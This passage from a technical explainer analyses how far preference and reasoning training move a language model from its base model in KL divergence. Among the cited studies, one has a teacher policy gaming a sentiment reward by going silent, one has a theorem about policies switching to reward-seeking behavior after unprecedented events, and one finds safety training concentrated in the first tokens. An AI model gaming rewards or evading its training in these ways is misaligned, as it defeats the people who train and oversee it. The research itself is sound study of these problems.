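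Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence of about log(pM), which is 12.6 nats when M = 300,000 and p = 1. The theorem's ceiling levels off at 13.3 nats and the simple strategy at 6.7, so the theory leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two. A smaller p lowers all three values. If only one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.01), the recommendation falls to 8 nats.

Each additional nat takes 2.7 times as much data. By this rule, the 5,000 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks would support 8.5 nats, between their targets of 6 and 10, and 20,000 comparisons would support 9.9. The predicted gains differ by only 8 percent, which fits their finding that the larger dataset did about equally well. Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimized policy, at 250 nats, would need about 10^108 comparisons.

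The figure of a dozen nats is an extrapolation, because the experiments went only as far as best-of-8,192, which reaches 8 nats. For the largest datasets, the true peak may lie beyond the range the team searched. The rewards also weren't exactly bell-shaped, since low scores were more spread out than high ones on the four prompts the team examined.

The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalize, as these did to 128 prompts they had never seen, but the theory represents this only through the fraction p. The theory doesn't predict harm either, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy further leaves the gold reward level. So log(pM) marks the point where more divergence stops raising the gold reward. How soon more divergence starts to lower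 it depends on how badly the actual proxy errs on unfamiliar text.

The rule counts only divergence that raises reward efficiently. If reinforcement learning needs ten times as much divergence as best-of-n to reach the same reward, a trained policy could pass 100 nats before it had learned all it could from 300,000 comparisons.

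## Which changes in behavior fit within a few dozen nats, and which do not?

With 30 nats, training can make a policy always do something that its reference model does once in 10 trillion responses, if the behavior is a single choice such as a role or a writing style. But 30 nats is not enough to strongly shift hundreds of unrelated word choices, or to fix the exact wording of a page of text. Both conclusions follow from the inequality used earlier to estimate the divergence of the 2019 news summarizers.

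### The two-outcome bound

Take any behavior that a response either shows or does not, such as opening with an apology. The reference model ρ shows it with probability q, and the policy π with probability p. The probability of a response that shows the behavior is the probability of the behavior times the probability of that response among all those that show it. Responses without the behavior work the same way. Taking the log ratio of the two models and averaging over the policy's responses splits the divergence into three parts:

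KL(π ‖ ρ) = p · log(p/q) + (1−p) · log[(1−p)/(1−q)]

+ p · (divergence among responses with the behavior)

+ (1−p) · (divergence among responses without it).

The last two lines can't be negative, so the first line is a lower bound on the divergence. This holds for every behavior and training method. It also holds when all the quantities are averages over many prompts, because a change that is uneven across prompts never gives a smaller average divergence than an even one with the same averages.

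A policy reaches the minimum if training changes only how often the behavior occurs, and preserves the relative odds among responses with the behavior and among those without it. When p = 1, the minimum is log(1/q), and the policy that achieves it is the reference model conditioned on the behavior. This policy gives zero probability to responses without the behavior and multiplies the probability of every other response by 1/q. Every response it can generate therefore has a log ratio of log(1/q), so the average log ratio is also log(1/q).

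| Frequency in the reference model | Nats to reach 10% | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 10^13 | 2.7 | 14.3 | 29.9 |

Making a behavior certain takes only 2.3 more nats for each tenfold drop in its starting frequency. A shift of ten nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful fiction, could raise a behavior from about 5 in 10 billion responses to half of all responses. A million samples from the reference model would almost certainly not include that behavior.

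These figures are the minimum divergence each change requires. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its base than the gain in reward requires, so a run with a reported divergence of 10 nats has usually changed behavior less dramatically than 10 nats would allow. A reported divergence rules out any change that requires more, but it can't show which of the remaining changes took place.

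Training a model to always produce exact wording requires a large divergence from the reference model. If the reference model gives each token in a 100-token passage a probability of 0.4, a policy that always writes that passage has a divergence of 92 nats. Strings that no person would write require far more. The high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by searching would take about 1,340 nats to produce every time.

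### Removing a behavior

When training eliminates a behavior (p = 0), the bound becomes −log(1−q). The minimum is 0.69 nats for a behavior that appears in half of the reference model's responses and 0.01 nats for one that appears in 1 percent of them. Making the 1 percent behavior appear in every response requires at least 4.6 nats, over 400 times as much.

Removing a behavior takes few nats when responses without it are already common, because the policy only has to choose among them. If the reference model does something in 999 responses out of 1,000, removing it takes 6.9 nats, the same as making a 1-in-1,000 behavior certain. Teaching refusals falls between these cases. If the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 10 percent of the time, making it always refuse that request takes 2.3 nats.

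Making a rare behavior rarer or more common barely changes the divergence from the reference model. Eliminating a dangerous answer that the reference model gives once in a million responses adds a millionth of a nat. Making that answer a thousand times more common, to 1 response in 1,000, adds 0.006 nats. A reported total of 6 or 10 nats is therefore no evidence about how training changed the rate of rare failures.

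### One choice or a hundred

Suppose the reference model writes 1 response in 1,000 as a stern schoolteacher, and the policy always does. The minimum KL divergence from the reference model is then 6.9 nats, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000. The role's vocabulary, opinions and sentence lengths add nothing to this minimum, because the reference model already produces them when it writes in that role.

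In general, the reference model ρ can be treated as a mixture. If a share w of its responses comes from some distribution ρ₁, then ρ gives every response at least w times the probability that ρ₁ gives it. The log ratio of ρ₁ to ρ is therefore at most log(1/w), so a policy that copies ρ₁ has a KL divergence from ρ of at most log(1/w) nats.

Suppose a response contains 100 places where the reference model is equally likely to use either of two phrasings, and training raises the probability of the preferred phrasing from 50 to 90 percent at each place. If the choices are independent, each place adds 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats, for a total of about 37. A response twice as long, with 200 such places, would total about 74.

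The same visible change may or may not fit within a few dozen nats, depending on the reference model. If 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's responses already favors the preferred phrasing 90 percent of the time throughout, the policy can copy those responses using at most 6.9 nats. Changing each choice separately takes more than that once there are more than 18 places where the choice comes up. Counting the changed words therefore can't show how many nats a change takes, because that depends on whether the reference model already makes those changes together in some of its responses.

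In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set up a case in which a one-time departure from the base model could account for most of the policy's divergence. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student. The reward was a classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. The team capped the policy's total divergence from the Mixtral base model at 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, rather than penalizing divergence.

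With 20 nats of divergence allowed, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence left room for many such replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the base model also predicted continued silence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted still more replies into the conversation and added divergence almost entirely when the switch was made. With 10 nats, the limit was too tight for the new spacing, and the teacher fell silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the trained teacher's above the base model's in only 11 percent of cases at 20 nats and 15 percent at 10 nats.

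The team then lengthened the conversation without raising the budget. If each silence had used up part of the budget, silences would have become a smaller share of the teacher's turns. Instead, their share stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that people who fine-tune language models should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. This is clearly right for one-time choices, since a longer response lowers the divergence per token while providing more text in which the new behavior can appear.

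They also point out that q is the model's probability for a behavior, which may be much higher than the behavior's frequency in human writing. Ten nats could make a behavior certain if its probability started at 1 in 22,000, but they doubt that even that small a share of conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence. A predictor that is unsure what comes next must give some probability to simple patterns, and training can amplify them. A policy can therefore be close to its base model but much farther from the human writing that the base model learned to predict.

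Their main theorem covers an extreme case, an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts behavior that pursues the reward regardless of the consequences. If the second takes Δ more bits to describe, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and data from before the event can't distinguish them. By the mixture argument, a policy can make the switch while staying within about 0.69 · Δ nats of the predictor, or 21 nats if Δ is 30. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened.

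Nobody can compute this ideal predictor, and real networks may rule out such hypotheses much more readily. The experiment shows that training can redirect a real base model into a simple pattern with a small KL divergence. This supports only part of the argument, because the theorem concerns policies that are simple because they maximize reward, and silence is simple for a different reason.

### Long tasks

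The probability of completing a task with many steps is a product over the steps, though the task can look like a single behavior because it either succeeds or fails. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which each step succeeds independently with probability s and one error ruins the task. A task of t steps then succeeds with probability s^t, and the longest task with an even chance of success has about ln(0.5)/ln(s) steps. By the two-outcome bound, making success certain requires t · log(1/s) nats.

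| Reliability per step | Length with an even chance of success | Success rate over 500 steps | Nats to make 500 steps certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | About 1 in 10^23 | 53 |
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 in 152 | 5.0 |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 61% | 0.5 |

In this model, guaranteeing success on a task takes 0.69 nats times the ratio of the task's length to the length at which the language model succeeds half the time. Thirty nats could therefore guarantee success on tasks up to about 43 times that length.

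Partial success probably requires more divergence in practice than the theoretical minimum. For the model with 90 percent reliability at each step, raising the chance of completing all 500 steps from practically zero to one half requires a divergence of at least 26 nats from the reference model. A policy achieves this minimum by writing half of its responses as the reference model would and making the other half flawless. A policy that instead improved equally at every step, until it completed all 500 half the time, would diverge by 49 nats.

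In practice, a model is not equally reliable at every step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The larger models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its sequences. The more mistakes the team inserted into earlier turns, the worse a model did on later ones. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

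This effect matters less for the number of nats needed to guarantee a flawless run than for ordinary performance. The probability of a flawless run is the product of each step's reliability *given that every earlier step was right*, so there are no earlier errors to cause new ones. But accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the team made the whole history correct. Assuming that every step is as reliable as the early ones would therefore underestimate the nats needed for a long task.

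There is also evidence that the constant-reliability model overstates the number of nats needed to make success certain. Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed AI agents' results on tasks, mostly in software, that take people different lengths of time. Hamilton fitted a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task, and for every model the risk fell. Under this curve, the number of nats grows in proportion to task length raised to a power κ, which Hamilton estimated at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. With those values, the 500-step task at 90 percent reliability needs 9 to 34 nats instead of 53, if the task length that gives an even chance of success stays the same.

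That range is very rough. Hamilton found that the new curve fit about as well as a standard logistic one, and that the two differ widely at extreme success rates. Task length is also hard to separate from difficulty in these data. Still, the 53 nats figure results from an assumption, and it could be several times lower for real tasks of that length.

### The same divergence goes further from a stronger base model

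A change of five nats is enough to make success on the 500-step task certain for the model with 99 percent reliability per step. The same change can raise the success rate of the model with 90 percent reliability to about 10 percent at most. A reader who saw only the final success rates might think preference training had changed the first model far more, but both models changed by the same amount, and the success rates differ because the reference models did.

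The KL coefficient β has the same problem. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out which β would bring a model to 90 percent correct when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that starts at 10 percent needs a β of 0.23, and one that starts at 50 percent needs 0.45. A model that starts at 90 percent needs no training. With β fixed at 0.455, the best policy has nine times the reference model's odds of a correct answer, whatever those odds are:

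| Reference model's success rate | Best policy's success rate | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 0.07 |

Dymetman recommends stating the target success rate, since the effect of a given β depends on the starting model. The divergence is easier to interpret than β, but interpreting it still requires knowing how likely the behavior was at the start. As pretraining improves and good behavior becomes more likely before preference training, a smaller divergence will be enough to make that behavior dependable.

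However, a policy that imitated a careless writer might have to move farther from a stronger base model than from a weaker one, because the stronger model is less likely to make certain mistakes.

### Penalized training as Bayesian updating

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum of penalized training, ρ · exp(r/β)/Z, has exactly this form. The reference model ρ is the prior, exp(r/β) corresponds to the fit with the evidence, and the ideal policy, which training tries to match, is the posterior.

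For two responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r₁ and r₂, the update is

log [ π(y₁)/π(y₂) ] = log [ ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂) ] + (r₁ − r₂)/β.

A reward difference of 1 therefore counts as 1/β nats of evidence. With Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05, that is 20 nats, enough to overcome prior odds of almost 500 million to one. With the β of 0.001 that Anthropic used in 2022, it is 1,000 nats, and reward would almost entirely determine the ideal policy. Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100 nats of KL divergence, so they had probably moved only part of the way to that ideal policy.

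Some requirements are absolute, such as Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The posterior assigns zero probability to every response that contains a curse and scales up the rest in proportion. If 5 percent of the reference model's responses contained a curse, the posterior would diverge from the reference model by 0.05 nats.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximizing reward alone leads, in the limit, to a model that writes only its highest-scoring response. Other methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as penalized training. The researchers infer that penalized training works because it matches a distribution. Anthropic's assistants stayed useful even though the penalty had almost no influence, which weakens this inference and suggests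 that stopping early can also prevent collapse.

The comparison with Bayesian inference is algebraically exact, but developers set the strength of the evidence when they choose β, whereas in ordinary inference the data determine it. Developers can also count the same evidence twice by resetting the reference model between rounds. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why Anthropic's reward rose with the square root of the divergence, though the bell-curve calculation above provides one explanation.

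*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same posterior whether the reward r comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. In matched experiments on Qwen3 models, methods that learned from the same kind of signal made nearly identical updates when the reference model covered the good responses well, but different updates when it covered them poorly.

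### When the reward is pass or fail

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the ideal policy multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer does too, and the policy approaches the base model conditioned on answering correctly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes this distribution as the proper goal of training on problems with checkable answers. The distribution's divergence from the base model is log(1/q), where q is now the base model's success rate.

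Dymetman proves that the conditioned model is closer to the base model than any other policy that is always correct. The divergence of any such policy from the base model is log(1/q) plus its divergence from the conditioned model. In one of Dymetman's examples, the base model has five possible answers, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. Conditioning on success raises the probabilities of those three to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, a divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model. A policy that always gives the first answer is also always correct, but its divergence is 2.30 nats, which is 1.61 nats more with no gain in accuracy.

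Both policies earn the same reward. Only the penalty favors the first, and it does so only slightly when it is weak. In practice, training often ends closer to the second, with higher accuracy and less variety. According to Dymetman, this is because a network can easily learn to repeat one correct answer but may be unable to represent all the correct answers in their original proportions.

A tiny experiment illustrates this. The responses were three-token sequences built from three possible tokens, and the nine whose first and last tokens matched were correct. The policy's choice of last token could depend only on the middle one, so it could not represent the conditioned model. The best policy that training found put 97 percent of its probability on three sequences when β was 0.2, and on one sequence when β was 0.1.

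Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that sampling noise also reduces variety on average, because real updates use small samples and their errors accumulate. They therefore penalize only the divergence among correct answers, which leaves the policy free to become correct more often. When they trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty that preserved about as much variety.

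Kruszewski and colleagues changed the training objective so that it can also penalize the trained model for abandoning correct answers that the base model would give. They tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Models trained with the versions that favored variety proved the most theorems when given 256 attempts, while those trained with versions closer to ordinary reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt.

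For any training run on checkable problems, the two-outcome bound limits how much of the divergence from the base model can come from solving a problem more often. If the base model solves the problem in half of its attempts, the limit is 0.69 nats. Any divergence beyond that comes from changes in how the policy answers, such as its style, its length or its choice among correct solutions.

### What an average over prompts can hide

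That calculation has to use the success rate on each problem, because an average rate can badly understate the nats required. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the source of the data that Hamilton reanalyzed, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate near one half would suggest that making success certain takes 0.69 nats. But if the true rates for the three groups were 1, one half and one in a billion, it would take an average of 7.1 nats, almost all of it from the tasks the agent always failed.

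Policies can change just as unevenly. Suppose that training moves a policy 6 nats on 999 prompts out of 1,000. The remaining prompt contains an unusual phrase, and on it the policy always does something the reference model would do once in 10^13 responses, which is a divergence of 29.9 nats. The average is 6.02 nats, and the usual noise in the estimate would make that indistinguishable from 6. If a team measured the divergence on 500 prompts drawn at random, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of them contained the phrase.

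## Where in a response is the divergence spent?

In most comparisons, the largest changes are at the first few tokens of a response and a small fraction of later ones. At the other positions, the trained model and its base model give nearly the same probabilities, given the same preceding text.

### Comparing two models on the same text

Researchers feed a finished response to both models. At each position, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the same prompt and preceding tokens. The KL divergence between these two distributions measures how much training changed the prediction at that position. By the chain rule described earlier, these values add up to the divergence per response when averaged over many responses written by the policy.

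The result can be very different if another model wrote the text. Suppose the base model refuses a certain request 10 percent of the time, the trained model refuses 99 percent of the time, and the first token determines whether the response is a refusal. That token contributes 2.2 nats whoever wrote the response, because both models have seen only the prompt. Now suppose the two models continue a refusal identically but differ by 50 nats over the rest of a compliant answer. Only 1 percent of the trained model's own responses comply, so the later positions add an average of 0.5 nats on its own text, compared with 50 nats on compliant answers from another source.

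*SafeSteer* (2026) contrasted log probabilities along a response to find the tokens that matter for safety. On text from the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this mostly selected line breaks, and training on those tokens badly damaged the model's safety.

Curves of divergence by token position can be misread in two ways. Divergence at each position is measured given the preceding text, so if training changes the first word and everything else follows from that word, the later positions show no divergence, even if the two models would have written completely different responses. Also, a peak at the start may not account for most of the total. For example, if the opening contributes 1 nat and each of 4,000 later tokens contributes 0.001 nats, the total is 5 nats, and 4 of those come from after the opening.

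### Chat models of 2023 and 2024

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had chat models answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing the most likely token. They then checked how the base model ranked each token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7 percent of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. They counted the remaining 7.8 percent as shifted.

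The shifted tokens were mostly related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. For example, in an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were all the base model's first choices given the preceding text.

A small share of shifted tokens can still produce a large divergence. A shifted token is outside the base model's top three, so its base probability is at most one quarter. If the chat model is almost certain of it, the log ratio is at least 1.4 nats. A 300-token response with 7.8 percent of its tokens shifted has about 23 such tokens, which would add up to 32 nats or more.

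The divergence fell as the response went on, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose toward 1. Soon after the fifth token, the base model ranked the chat model's token below 5 on average. We should expect part of the fall in divergence from any base model, because it continues whatever kind of document it receives, and by position 100 it has 100 tokens of an assistant's answer to continue.

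The team also tried to get the same behavior without training by giving base models a fixed prompt with a general instruction and three sample exchanges. In some comparisons, the prompted models matched or outperformed Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

These results provide little evidence about preference training in particular. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and only Llama-2-Chat was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, yet the share of shifted tokens was similarly low in all three pairs.

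*Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison on Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B. The less certain the base model was of its next token, the more often the chat model's first choice differed from the base model's. The base model's confidence alone was a good predictor of these disagreements.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) covers only harmful requests, using a benchmark of 330. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent. The researchers then forced the base models to start with a refusal and had GPT-4 judge the rest of the response.

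| Forced opening | Harmful responses, base Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, base Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so training could make a model refuse by changing little more than the first few tokens of its response.

For both model pairs, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" there. But they measured it on harmful answers written by a third model, which the chat models would almost never produce. The peak at the first token is still valid, for the reason given above. The low values after it show that training changed little about how the models would continue a harmful answer already under way. They don't show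 the divergence across one of Llama's own refusals, which can run to 325 tokens and could differ from the base model's wording at many points.

Qi and colleagues argue that preference training scores only the responses the policy itself writes. Once the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, few responses with other openings are scored, so the reward provides little signal for changing what follows those openings.

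Other ways of training for safety produce different curves. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a reasoning model to work through safety questions before answering. The model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but very low on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the user's intent and then commits to a decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. Both versions, however, differ sharply from the plain base model from the first token onward, because the base model starts answering immediately.

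### Which tokens reasoning training changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained for reasoning. One was trained with DAPO, a method with no divergence penalty and a loose limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The other, SimpleRL, was more tightly constrained. The comparison used the trained models' own solutions to problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

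The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. It is the mean of the two models' KL divergences from the average of their two distributions. It can't exceed 0.69 nats, however unlikely a token was under the base model, so summing the values across tokens doesn't give the total divergence for the response. The team counted a change as large if it reached 0.1. When there are only two possible tokens, raising the probability of one from 50 to 90 percent gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of almost exactly 0.1 nats and a KL divergence of 0.37 nats.

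More than 83 percent of positions showed almost no change under DAPO, and more than 98 percent under SimpleRL. The average change was largest at the start of a response, declined through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses were much less regular, with large changes scattered throughout.

The word at a given position was a poor guide to whether training had changed the choice there. "The" was among the most common words at heavily changed positions, but the great majority of its occurrences were at positions that had hardly changed.

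Even where the change was large, the trained model's new first choice was usually already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three tokens in more than 80 percent of cases under DAPO and 90 percent under SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a base probability below 1 percent.

This pattern depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a method that made tokens with a base probability below 1 in 1,000 the most likely choice more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. Making one such token certain adds at least 6.9 nats of divergence, so a handful of them would add a few dozen nats.

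Other comparisons found changes at words that direct an argument. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports shifts at "But" and "So", and *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports them at words tied to calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions. In *ReMiT*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found the largest gaps at words such as "Therefore" and "boxed", the command that marks a final answer. They compared the reasoning model with a model that had not yet gone through mid-training, the last stage of pretraining, which uses selected high-quality text. The gap was much smaller after mid-training, so some of what looks like the effect of reinforcement learning can come from using a base model from too early in training.

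### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the changed tokens matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write and replaced its token with the other model's wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set threshold. They capped the number of replacements, and once the cap was reached, the first model finished alone. The table shows roughly how many replacements the first model needed to match the other's accuracy, not counting those where both models chose the same token.

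| Problems | Training | Main writer | Tokens replaced | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
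| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | Over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | Under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the base model's replacement tokens looked reasonable, and many meant the same as the tokens they replaced, but they still led to incorrect solutions.

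The method partly guarantees this result. If the trained model chooses every token on which the two models disagree, the mixture must behave much like the trained model. The result is still informative because the many small differences at other tokens seem to contribute little to accuracy.

Changes described as "sparse" can also differ widely in total divergence. If each replaced token reflected a shift in probability from 50 to 90 percent, the total would be 14 nats for SimpleRL's 38 tokens and about 100 nats for DAPO's 280.

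The team also tried giving heavily changed tokens more weight during training. Average accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 42.5 to 45.1 percent, which they take as support for the view that these tokens matter. But giving more weight to the *least* changed tokens raised it to 44.9 percent, so this experiment doesn't show that either kind matters more.

### How much the opening accounts for

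Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a much stronger concentration in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. They trained both base models on mathematics problems without prior supervised fine-tuning or a divergence penalty. The KL divergence peaked within the first two tokens and was small afterward, whether the trained model or the base model had written the text.

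Training mainly made certain openings more common. The probability of starting with a period, a blank line and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo, and the probability of starting with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. These changes require a divergence of at least 0.7 nats for Olmo and 1.2 nats for Qwen, by the two-outcome bound.

The team then forced the base models to begin this way. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this recovered essentially the whole gain from reasoning training. Olmo's accuracy rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version with reasoning training. Qwen's rose from 72 to 87 percent, about the level of its trained version.

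In another test on Olmo, one model wrote the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other wrote the rest.

| | Base model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's opening | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained model's opening | 77.7% | 75.1% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on which model wrote the opening. But the opening ended at the first blank line, which could come well after the first few tokens, so some of the base model's openings may already have committed the response to a wrong answer.

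"Okay" worked nearly as well without the blank line, at 74.9 percent, but the base model gives it a probability of only about 1 in 77,000 directly after the prompt. Making it certain there would take 11.3 nats of divergence. The period and blank line take 1.4 and work just as well as the full opening. Reinforcement learning would also have been unlikely to discover "Okay" without the blank line, because a run of 300 steps with 512 responses each would include only about two responses that began that way.

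None of the openings tested helped Llama-3.1-8B, and the best added only 2 to 3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions unprompted. Such differences between models may partly explain why Meng and colleagues had to replace dozens or hundreds of tokens to transfer the gains. They used a different base model and harder problems, and they replaced tokens throughout the response, wherever the models disagreed.

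### Supported and unsupported claims

Divergence can also be compared by content. *Features as Rewards* trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, to make fewer false claims, and measured the divergence on the names and other specifics in its long factual answers.

| Text written by | Nats per token, supported specifics | Nats per token, unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
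| Trained model | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The divergence was 31 percent higher on unsupported specifics in the original model's text and 24 percent higher in the trained model's. The paper's main text gives the difference as 10 to 20 percent. The divergence varied widely between answers, with standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.012, about half the averages or more.

The paper interprets the difference as a sign that training changed the model mainly where it tends to be wrong. The difference could also arise because models are less certain when they make things up, and *Nudging* found that trained and base models disagree most at uncertain positions. In either case, the trained model's probabilities for these tokens moved by only about 0.01 to 0.02 nats, yet it made about 10 percent fewer false claims when answering without corrections along the way.

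### From reasoning models to chat models

Given the same text, both chat and reasoning models usually choose the same next token as their base models, and many of the exceptions are at openings and connecting words. Beyond this general pattern, findings about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

The chat comparisons cover all training after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, whereas the main reasoning comparisons isolate a single stage of reinforcement learning. To isolate preference training in the same way, researchers would have to compare a preference-trained model with the fine-tuned model it started from, using the preference-trained model's responses.

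The rewards also differ. In reasoning training, a response is rewarded for reaching the right answer, so a change in wording that doesn't affect the answer doesn't raise the reward. A preference reward model scores the whole response, so a warmer tone or clearer layout in any paragraph can raise the score. Preference training may therefore spread its divergence more evenly across the response than reasoning training does.

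The swapping experiments also measured only accuracy. A gain in mathematics can come from 38 tokens, but a change in honesty or in willingness to disagree with the user might take more or fewer.

### Does concentrated mean shallow?

A change to a few tokens can greatly affect everything after them, as it did for Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher. Wang and colleagues nearly doubled Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500 by forcing the openings of its responses, without changing its weights.

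The openings affected refusals as well as mathematics. When the team made the base version of Olmo start with "I'm sorry", it refused harmless requests, including one about stopping a Python process, as well as dangerous ones. With the opening that improved its mathematics, it reasoned about each request first and refused more selectively, and only 0.2 percent of its responses to unsafe requests were harmful.

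These few words have such a large effect because of what the base model learned earlier. "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training. When responses started with "Chicken", the new model scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data.

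"Shallow" does fit in Qi and colleagues' sense that training leaves the model's behavior mostly unchanged after other openings. Olmo is a clear example, because the trained model did barely better than the base model once the base model had written the opening.

Where a token is inserted also matters. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response, the base model's accuracy rose from 38 percent to about 70 percent. Inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 percent.

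## How does the amount compare with supervised fine-tuning and reasoning training?

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's next-token probabilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, even when both use the same problems. But reasoning models write thousands of tokens per response, so their total divergence can be much larger than that of the preference-trained models described earlier.

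### The same problems, two kinds of training

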